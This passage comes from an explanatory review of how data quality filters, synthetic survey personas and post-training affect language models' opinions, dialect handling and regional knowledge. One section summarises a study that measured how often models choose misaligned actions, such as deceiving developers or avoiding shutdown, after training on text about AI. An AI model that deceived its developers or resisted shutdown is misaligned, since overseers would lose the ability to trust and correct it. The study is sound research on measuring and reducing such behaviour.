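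Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring a model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found, by contrast, that the language of a question can strongly steer a model towards a country's opinions. The difference may be because Durmus and colleagues tested a single model trained mostly on English. Both studies found that models match the opinions of a few countries well and those of most countries poorly.

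### Synthetic respondents

Companies and researchers now use models as synthetic respondents. They give a model a description of a person, called a persona, and ask it to answer as that person. Much recent work tests whether models can reproduce a group's views on request in this way, not which views they give by default.

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election study. The models varied widely in quality and did poorly on subgroups, although advocates of synthetic respondents often present subgroup estimates as a strength.

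Suchecki and Florès built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how much they identified with 21 personal values. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions on attitudes as each person, then compared these answers with the person's own.

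The personas predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Real people with the same background often disagree, whereas the models tended to give one typical answer for each kind of person. The correlation between a model's answer and the real person's answer was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

The clearest missing group is people with no interest in politics. Of the real people, 20.1% said they were "not at all interested", but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80% of the personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of people. People with no interest in politics presumably write little about it online, so a gap in the training text could explain the result. Post-training that favors engaged, public-spirited answers could explain it equally well, and Suchecki and Florès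 say their design cannot separate the two. Their prompts, all in English, also told the models to play a "consumer", which may have affected answers about politics.

Country also accounted for 32% of the predictable part of people's answers, but only 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini, which relied more on personal values. For example, GPT-5-mini predicted support for reducing income differences mainly from how much a person valued equal treatment, but the person's country better predicted the real answers. In absolute terms, country affected GPT-5-mini's answers less than it affected people's, and Gemini's answers more.

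### How matching averages can hide missing people

A synthetic sample can match a group's overall answers to each question and still leave out some of its members. Suppose 100 rural residents answer two questions, one about a bus plan and one about a fuel tax, and a model simulates 100 rural residents answering the same questions.

| | Real people | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|
| For both | 60 | 40 |
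| Against the bus plan only | 10 | 30 |
| Against the fuel tax only | 10 | 30 |
| Against both | 20 | 0 |

In both samples, 30% oppose the bus plan and 30% oppose the fuel tax, so the samples match perfectly when compared one question at a time. But a fifth of the real people have no counterpart in the synthetic sample.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure for this problem, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, and the measure looks at how far each real person is from the nearest synthetic one:

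coverage gap = 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest synthetic person / 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person

The 95th percentile is the distance that 95% of people fall within, so the measure reflects mainly the people with the poorest matches without depending on a few extreme cases. A second sample of real people would score about 1. A score of 1.27 means the 95th-percentile distance to the synthetic sample is 27% greater than the distance to other real people.

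Kumagae and Kaneko also calculated the reverse ratio, starting from each synthetic person and finding the nearest real one. They used 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from an American election study, with respondents from the United States only. For each comparison, they took 100 real people who shared certain traits, such as sex and age, and 100 synthetic people with the same traits.

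| | Values survey: gap | Values survey: reverse | Election study: gap | Election study: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Each answer drawn separately from real answers | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

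All six models left some real people without a close match. Llama, Gemma and Gemini had reverse ratios below 1, so their synthetic people clustered around typical real people and left out those with less common views. On the election study, the other three models produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample.

The last row comes from a simple program that drew each answer at random from the real answers to that question, regardless of the person's other answers. The program covered people better than any of the six models. This comparison favors the program, because it had access to the answers of the people in the test, while the models were given only their traits. A second sample of real people is a fairer comparison, and every model fell short of that too.

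Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the models' answers to nearly match the distribution of real answers to each question. The gap narrowed but stayed between 1.13 and 1.23. Larger models helped somewhat. On the election study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the simple program, though they too clustered more around typical people.

The models may link opinions too closely. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, on 52 attitudes. One answer predicted the others much better among synthetic people than among real ones. A synthetic sample would therefore contain too few people with unusual mixtures of views, such as religious conservatives who want higher taxes.

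### How often models predict each country

Other tests look at whether a model mentions a place at all. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, gave ten base models 955 openings such as "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 countries coming next. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers. A country counted as erased if its share of speakers was more than three times its predicted probability. They combined the shortfalls into one number:

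erasure = sum over erased countries of [share of speakers × log(share of speakers / predicted probability)]

A country with 4% of the speakers and a predicted probability of 1% would add 0.04 × log 4, or about 0.055.

All ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini, meaning they gave these countries much lower probabilities than their numbers of English speakers would suggest. None of the models erased any of 105 other countries. GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Larger models did no better than small ones.

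The models' predictions closely followed how often their training data mentioned each country. Measured against English speakers, erasure was 0.46 both for GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the Pile, and for the country mentions in the Pile itself. Measured against those mentions, GPT-NeoX's erasure was only 0.08. Post-training cannot explain this, because these are base models. Schwöbel and colleagues still describe the link as a correlation and say they have not established the cause by experiment.

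The result also depends on what counts as a fair share. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) states the test's assumption that if 10% of English speakers are Indian, a model should complete "I live in" with India 10% of the time. But many people who speak English as a second language seldom write in it, so a target based on who writes English online would give a different list of erased countries. A model may also split a name such as "Uganda" into three tokens, and the method multiplies their probabilities, which tends to give a lower figure than for a one-token name.

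Frequent mentions of a country don't show that a model can reproduce its people's views. Kazemi and co-authors (2024) tested this ability in GPT-4o using the World Values Survey. Libovický (2026) reports in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that the amount of digital text in a country's main language accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o reproduced its people's values. Error rates were five times as high for languages with little text. Newer tests such as INCLUDE and CulturalBench use factual questions about particular regions and cultures.

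### Wording, forced choices and the choice of questions

A model's apparent opinions can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models in several ways. These are the results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, as the average squared difference from Americans' answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Single most likely answer | Answers sampled at random |
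|---|---|---|
| Model gives only a score | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Model explains its reasons first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. The same model therefore appears close to Americans under one procedure, but further from them than Germans are from Iranians under another. The procedure that best matched average answers also produced answers that were far more rigidly connected to each other than people's are. Shor and colleagues likewise found severe sensitivity to prompt wording, so a small difference between two groups' scores is weak evidence unless it appears under several wordings.

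Multiple-choice questions also force a model to take a position it might avoid in conversation. The models in OpinionQA refused as little as 1% to 2% of the time, although developers often train chatbots not to take sides on contentious issues. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the opinions they measured would appear in ordinary conversations.

The choice of questions affects which group a model appears closest to. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion, so a survey with more questions about religion could have given a different result. OpinionQA covers only subjects that an American pollster chose to ask Americans about. Libovický left out questions on income, health and personal experience because models would probably refuse them, but these may be the subjects on which poorer people's answers differ most. The human answers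 also contain the kinds of errors that the total survey error framework describes. For example, in a country where criticizing the government is dangerous, some people will not tell an interviewer what they think.

### Tracing a gap back to a filter

These tests measure a trained model, so none can show by itself that a quality filter caused a gap. As with the dialect gaps, the gap could also come from the crawl, the training mix or post-training. Testing a base model rules out only post-training.

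GPT-3 illustrates the difficulty. In the audit by Gururangan and colleagues, a rebuilt version of its filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer and better-educated places. Yet davinci's survey answers were closer to those of poor Americans than rich ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the filter's bias had carried over into opinions. The filter may still have shifted the model's opinions toward those of richer people. Poorer people's answers may simply be more evenly spread, which would raise their similarity score, and a GPT-3 trained on unfiltered text might have been closer still to poorer Americans. OpenAI has not published such a model.

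## Training models on differently filtered data

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by training two models that differ only in whether the filter ran on their data, then giving both the same tests. This is expensive, so most such experiments use small models, and they usually measure exam scores or toxic language. A brief literature search found no experiment that changed only a quality filter and then measured a model's opinions.

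### Two experiments from 2023

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They used the quality classifier from Google's PaLM model, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites counted as good text, and Perspective for toxicity. They ran each classifier over C4 at several cut-offs, trained a model on the remaining text, and then trained it a little further on each test task. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on all of C4.

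| Filter | Share of data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Quality, reversed to remove the best pages | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity, reversed to remove the least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |

An audit of the data would not have shown which subjects these gains would be in. The quality classifier gives books high scores, but every quality filter made the models worse at questions about books, by 2.2% to 6.7%. The mildest filter raised performance on academic and biomedical questions by about 6%, even though the classifier gives text in those fields low scores. A filter can therefore remove much of the writing on a subject without making the model worse at it.

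One reason is that the remaining text can contain the same information as the text that was removed. When Longpre and colleagues removed the academic sources from the Pile, performance on academic questions rose by 2.2%. When they removed its Common Crawl pages, performance on those questions fell by 5.9%, presumably because the web covers many academic subjects too. This substitution works for facts but should work less well for opinions, since a news article can supply the date of a cut in bus service but may not include what residents thought of it.

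The quality filters also made the models write more toxic text. In the Pile, books had high quality scores but also contained a lot of profanity and sexual content, so a filter that favors text like books may also keep some of this content.

In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues tested whether further training erases the effects of pretraining data. They trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each one further on tasks from particular years. Even when the task data came from the right year, each year of mismatch in the pretraining data lowered scores by about 0.4 points. In a model with 20 million parameters, the drop was under 0.1 points. So the choice of pretraining text can still matter after later training, and may matter more in larger models.

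None of these tests asked the models for opinions. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did measure opinions, but they changed the training text far more drastically than a quality filter would. They continued pretraining two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts in the same three categories. They first used a classifier to remove hateful posts and articles. The models then responded to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

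Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the scores close to either extreme.

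If text chosen for its politics usually moves a model by a point or two on a 20-point scale, a filter that changes the balance of opinion by a few percentage points should move it much less. The comparison is rough, because Feng and colleagues added their text after the models' pretraining, while a filter affects the whole corpus. Critics have also called the test's scoring unclear and its statements vague, and it concentrates on Western debates.

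The political text also affected a task that did not involve stating opinions. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the one trained on right-leaning posts. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored lower, at 85.1 compared with 86.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that a skew could affect a model's judgments even if it never shows up in survey answers.

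### Filters and dialect

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence on dialect. The researchers trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing the pages that Perspective rated most toxic, using three cut-offs that kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. To measure toxicity, they had each model write sets of 25 passages without a prompt. At least one passage was toxic in 16% of the sets from the standard model and 4% of the sets from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. When the models had to continue a toxic opening, the rate fell from 87% to 41%.

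The filtering reduced toxicity, but Welbl and colleagues found that it also made models worse at predicting text, disproportionately so for text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. This is probably because toxicity classifiers are known to overrate the toxicity of such text. C4's blocklist had already removed many of these pages before the experiment, so the comparison probably understates the total effect of filtering for toxicity.

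*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern for methods that make an existing model less toxic, including one that steers it away from toxic words as it generates text. Detoxification made the models disproportionately worse at predicting African American English and lowered the quality of the text they generated from prompts in that dialect.

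The closest evidence on quality filters comes from Penedo and colleagues, whose FineWeb model predicted tweets in African American English better than their FineWeb-Edu model did. The FineWeb model also predicted Reddit posts and general web text better, so the educational filter may have made the FineWeb-Edu model worse at informal writing in general. Testing both models on standard English tweets with the same content would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

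### Regional knowledge in filtered models

The most detailed recent experiment is by Sabolčec and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland. They wanted to use the English classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM on text in other languages. A language model translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, and the classifiers scored the translations. The team then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages, so that new pages wouldn't need translating.

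They kept the top 10% of pages in each language and trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained other models on FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which had been deduplicated and filtered with rules but not with a quality classifier. They also tested two versions of FineWeb2-HQ, an earlier multilingual filter.

One of the tests was INCLUDE, a set of questions on regional knowledge in many languages. These are the shares of correct answers:

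| Data selection | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 28.2% | 30.1% | 38.0% |
| FineWeb2-HQ | 28.7% | 30.3% | 37.8% |
| FineWeb2-HQ, extended to more languages | 29.6% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 29.1% | 30.8% | 38.2% |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 29.4% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The filtered models did slightly better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. These results show no sign that quality filtering damages regional knowledge, but the gains are too small to show that it helps. An earlier study from the same group, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026), changed only the random choice of examples used to train a classifier. This shifted a model's average accuracy across a set of tests by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 points in French. Scores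 on a single test such as INCLUDE probably vary more.

INCLUDE is also not an independent test of the FineWeb2-HQ filters, because their developers used INCLUDE questions among the examples of good text. Selecting pages that resemble a test should raise a model's score on that test. The adapted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers do not have this problem, and models trained on their selections still did at least as well as those trained without a quality classifier.

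How much of a model's training used the filtered text matters more here than the model's size. Only the smallest models used filtered text from the start, for 100 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter models shared their first 200 billion tokens and differed in the last 50 billion. The largest models shared their first 9.5 trillion tokens and differed only in the last 63 billion, or 0.7% of the total. The largest models' similar scores are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer filtered the whole corpus.

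Turki and colleagues also found a hint that strict filtering can discard useful regional text. They used the same multilingual classifier to keep either 10% or 15% of French and Spanish pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the pages kept.

| INCLUDE score | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.7% | 34.9% |
| Top 10% of pages | 42.2% | 38.9% |
| Top 15% of pages | 47.3% | 40.4% |

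The classifier was trained on INCLUDE questions, which could explain why both filtered models beat the unfiltered one. This training does not explain the gain from keeping more pages, because both settings used the same classifier. Chance could explain the Spanish gain but is less likely to explain the French one.

### CulturalBench and the missing comparison

Sabolčec and colleagues also tested their largest models on CulturalBench, which covers cultural knowledge about different countries, to check whether adapting an English classifier to other languages itself adds bias. One version of the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on pages in all the languages, and another only on English pages.

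| Model with 8 billion parameters | Average score on CulturalBench |
|---|---|
| Before the last 63 billion tokens | 57.6% |
| FineWeb2-HQ, extended | 61.4% |
| Adapted classifier, all languages | 61.6% |
| Adapted classifier, English only | 59.3% |

The model trained on data filtered by the English-only classifier scored 2.3 points lower than the model trained on data filtered by the classifier that had learned from all the languages. We would expect this if the English-only classifier was worse at recognizing good writing about other cultures. But there was only one model of each kind, and in smaller models that each learned a single language, the two classifiers led to similar average scores on INCLUDE, 36.0% and 35.3%.

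The scores for single countries are even less certain. Brazil's scores were either 36% or 40%, which would fit nine and ten correct answers out of 25. If there were only 25 questions, those scores differ by a single answer.

Sabolčec and colleagues did not report a CulturalBench score for the model trained without a quality classifier, so the results allow a comparison of quality filters but cannot show whether quality filtering itself harms cultural knowledge. They conclude only that adapting a classifier to more languages does not inherently add a regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier had none.

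Their method also prevented the classifier from favoring one language over another, such as English over Basque, because they kept a tenth of the pages in every language and so preserved each language's share of the corpus. The classifier gave lower scores to text in languages it had not learned from, so a single cut-off for all languages would have removed more of those pages. Within a language, though, a classifier could still give higher scores to pages from Portugal than to pages from Brazil.

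Filtering that does reduce the share of other languages can have a clearer effect. *FineVision* (2025), which introduces a training set for models that process images, cites an experiment by Pouget and co-authors on web images and their captions. Keeping only the English captions made a model worse at understanding other cultures and at recognizing images from poorer households. It also raised the model's scores on Western-centered tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the filter improved the model.

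### Whether small models are a good guide

Most of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and it isn't clear how the effect of a filter changes with size. Mohri and colleagues found that their larger models eventually did best when trained on unfiltered text, and that the larger the model, the earlier in training this happened.

*Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) reports almost the opposite for Portuguese. Its developers took existing models that had seen little Portuguese and trained them further on either 100 billion tokens of general web text or two passes through the 10 billion most educational tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model did better in every category of test with the educational text, despite the much shorter training. The advantage was less consistent for the 1.1-billion-parameter model.

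The two results can both be right, because the Portuguese models had already been trained on other languages and then received a fixed amount of training, unlike the models of Mohri and colleagues. But the results provide no simple rule for predicting how a filter would affect a much larger model, and neither experiment measured opinions.

### Removing a subject and adding to it

A filter can also change how a model says it would act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave badly from reading about AI systems that behave badly. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to find pages that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the corpus, and replaced them with other pages from the corpus. They trained two more models on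 the full corpus plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well, and the other's described them behaving badly.

The team then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They based some questions on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote their extra documents to match only the article questions. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

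| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Removed by a blocklist | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on good behavior | 9% | 6% |

Removing the subject reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions. This is good evidence that a filter can change the values a base model expresses, though the team trained only one model of each kind. Adding documents about good behavior reduced misaligned choices by 36 points, using much less text than the filter had removed. The added documents also reduced misaligned choices on the textbook questions, so the model had not merely memorized answers to particular situations.

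The timing of the added text mattered less than its content. When the team added the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. This result affects how to interpret the largest EPFL models. A small amount of late text can change a model considerably if it directly addresses the test's subject, but ordinary web pages contain few passages that directly address any one question.

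These findings may not carry over to the opinions of human groups. The questions addressed the model as an AI, and the added documents described what AIs do, so the model could imitate the AIs in those documents. A question about rural buses doesn't tell the model which role to take. The blocklist also removed an entire subject, whereas a quality filter usually removes only some of the pages on a subject.

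Post-training weakened the effects but did not eliminate them. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the ordinary corpus then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with documents on good behavior chose it 9% of the time. The model trained with extra documents on bad behavior also did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse before post-training. They suggest that seeing more examples of bad behavior may make it easier to train a model not to behave that way. If so, even the direction of a base model's skew does not always predict how the finished assistant will be skewed.

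### How post-training changes a skew

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this stage with opinions from real surveys. They took questions from OpinionQA on which two American groups had different majority answers: 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided people by education, and 104 by religion. They wrote 25 versions of each training question and paired them with one group's majority answer or the other's. For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

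They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets, using common methods of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce sample answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains it to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the model produce several answers and rewards the better ones. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. The team measured the result with an agreement score:

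agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

Suppose 60% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model matches the Democratic majority on 150 questions and the Republican majority on 50. Its agreement score is 0.75, so post-training has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

All five combinations of methods amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. The amplification remained when the team used the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most likely one. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and asking models to reason before answering mostly removed it. The models also moved towards the favored group on questions that the training data did not cover, though by less. Post-training on a few political subjects can therefore change a model's opinions on others,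 including ones where its pretraining data was balanced.

The same experiments suggest that post-training can override a leaning from pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set, most of the models showed no strong preference for either group, regardless of their leanings after pretraining. But this required fine-tuning on answers to the specific questions on which the groups disagreed. Developers can write such answers only for disagreements that someone has noticed, and a filter may remove opinions that nobody thought to ask about.

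How easily the team could remove a political preference depended on the training method. They first used supervised fine-tuning to give 11 copies of a Llama model different political preferences, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy back to an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data changed the copies' preferences little, and a strongly partisan copy needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced. For some copies, no mixture of answers restored the balance when the combination of training methods included GRPO.

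Developers often finish post-training with preference optimization or reinforcement learning. If a skew from pretraining behaves like the ones in this experiment, balanced data at those stages might not remove it. But Liu and colleagues created their skews in post-training, using direct answers to survey questions. A skew from a filter would come from many documents that seldom answer such questions directly, so it might be easier or harder to change.

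Two models with the same final opinions can also differ in how easily those opinions can be changed, which a survey of the finished models would not reveal. After training, the team tried several interventions to change the models' answers. One changed 2% of the answers of models that had leaned Republican from the first stage of training, but 10% of the answers of models that had started neutral and become Republican later.

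## Attempts to correct the skew

In the bus example, a filter kept 12% of city people's pages and 6% of country people's, so country people's share of the corpus fell from 20% to 11.1%. A developer could try to reverse this by changing the examples of good text used to train the classifier, setting separate cut-offs, repeating the surviving pages, collecting new text, or retraining the finished model. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from test scores or from how well a model predicts text, not from the opinions in its answers.

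### Changing what counts as good text

A developer can add other kinds of writing to the reference corpus. The casual bus post scored 0.08 because "lol", "mum" and "gotta" were rare in that corpus. If the developer added enough forum posts to make those words as common there as on the rest of the web, their weights would fall to zero and the post's score would rise to 0.45. Under GPT-3's rule, its chance of being kept would rise from about 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 100. The careful post, with its 49 in 100 chance, would still be far more likely to be kept, because "council" and "withdrew" would still raise its score.

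Salesforce's *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes using several classifiers, each trained on a different source of good text. The developers increased the share of high-scoring pages separately for each classifier and then merged the results, so a page could benefit from a high score on one classifier even if it scored low on the others. Another option is to train the classifier on more varied pages. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developers spread their labeled pages over many topics and formats. They also tested the classifier on hand-picked hard cases, such as well-written pages about taboo subjects, which a word blocklist would remove.

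A filter that uses a local reference corpus can disproportionately remove pages from the source of that corpus. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter that compares each page's five-character sequences with those in 2,221 Somali Wikipedia articles of at least 200 words, and drops the 15% of pages with the least overlap. The filter removed 20.6% of the pages from Somali Wikipedia but only 5.8% of those from CC100, a web corpus. This may be because Wikipedia's shorter articles contain many names and few ordinary sentences.

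The same written standard can favor different subjects in different languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied FineWeb-Edu's scale of educational value to Romanian. They had Google's Gemma 3 rate a million pages and trained a small classifier on the ratings. Pages about food made up similar shares of the Romanian and English text before filtering, but the Romanian filter raised that share while the English one lowered it. The cause could be the use of different AI raters or a difference between Romanian and English food pages.

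### Separate cut-offs for topics, formats and languages

In stratified selection, a developer divides pages into groups and decides how much to keep from each. Keeping the best 12% of each group's pages would leave 240 by country people and 960 by city people, which restores country people's 20% share. This requires a label on every page, and few pages state who wrote them. Topic and format are easier to label.

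*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The researchers drew up the categories by hand and revised them after seeing how a large language model applied them. They then had the model label about 100,000 pages and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. Where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time.

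They used the labels to measure how two quality filters change the mix of a 200-billion-token web corpus when nobody sets any quotas.

| | Share of the corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
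| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the combined share of blogs and comment sections, where people write about their own lives, from 31% of the corpus to 21%, while DCLM's filter raised it to 38%. So a finding that one quality filter removes ordinary people's writing may not hold for another.

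Wettig, Lo and colleagues tested whether filters work because they change the mix of topics and formats. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. Training on the unfiltered corpus gave an average score of 51.6% on nine tests, and training on pages selected by FineWeb-Edu's filter gave 54.2%. When they copied that filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each combination, the score was 53.8%, which is 84% of the filter's gain. For DCLM's filter, the same procedure gave only 35% of the gain.

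These results suggest that a quota keeping each topic and format at its original share might remove most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter on these tests. DCLM's filter would probably keep more of its gain, because that gain depends more on which pages the filter picks within each topic and format. Testing this directly would require training models on filtered text with the original mix.

Quotas can also raise test scores if a developer chooses them for that purpose. Wettig, Lo and colleagues searched for the mix that would do best on two tests, then took the pages that a quality filter rated highest within each combination of topic and format. Adding the quotas raised the average test score from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter, and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM's. But the best mix depended heavily on the test. It was 26% science and technology and 1% home and hobbies for the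 academic exam MMLU, but 2% science and technology and 17% home and hobbies for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A mix chosen to match a population's opinions would presumably differ from both.

Separate cut-offs for each language are already common. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares several ways to set them. One removes the same fraction of each language's text as the English rule removes from English. Another adjusts the English threshold according to the typical value in the new language. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% of every language's text, but the best fraction may vary by language. Turki and colleagues found that keeping 10% was too strict for French and Spanish, and that 56% worked best for another language.

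A developer can also replace the cut-off with a lottery. In *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues sampled pages according to their quality rating, s:

chance of selection ∝ e^(s / τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how much the rating matters. At a temperature of 2, a page rated two points above another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn next, and at 0.5 it is 55 times as likely. Models trained on only the top-rated pages did very well on some tests and poorly on others, while a temperature of 2 gave more even results. Random sampling also gives every page some chance of selection, which survey weighting requires.

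Stratified filtering preserves only the balance among the labeled categories. For example, a quota could keep politics at 8% of the corpus while the filter removed mostly one side's pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues themselves warn that a few fixed categories can hide important differences.

### Repeating the text that survives

If no more of group B's pages are available, a developer can repeat the ones that passed the filter. In the bus example, group A has 960 pages left and group B has 120. To return B to 20% of the pages without cutting A, the developer must include each of B's pages twice, which makes 240 pages out of 1,200, counting repeats. If B's pages are half as long as A's and the goal is 20% of the tokens, the developer must include each of them four times.

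*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating a whole corpus a few times is nearly as good as using new text, and that the benefit fades quickly after about 16 passes. Repeating only one part of a corpus may be safer. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models with up to 805 million parameters, mixing a small amount of scarce text with plenty of ordinary web text. The scarce text included German, French, Swahili and mathematics. The number of passes is:

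passes = scarce text's share of training × total training tokens / tokens of scarce text

With 50 million tokens of German and 10 billion tokens of training, a 10% share for German means 20 passes. Models predicted the scarce text best after as many as 15 to 20 passes, depending on the amount of text and training. Each pass still adds less than the one before, which Sedova and colleagues express as:

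effective tokens = unique tokens × [1 + c(1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/c))]

The constant c has to be estimated from experiments. If c were 10, two passes would be worth 1.95 times the unique text, 20 passes 9.5 times, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 times.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It held a subject's share of training constant and replaced some of its new text with repeats. Two passes over Wikipedia text did little harm, but more made predictions much worse. For mathematics, even four passes did little harm. The harder a subject was to predict, the fewer times its text could be repeated without harm. Yang found that models predict African American English less well than standard English, so the same limit might apply to dialect text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

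Repeating pages can also waste compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating a moderately large set a moderate number of times does the most damage. In the worst case for a 344-million-parameter model, repeated pages took up a tenth of the training compute, and the model was no better than one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. Li, Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating mathematics hardly affected predictions of news or scientific papers.

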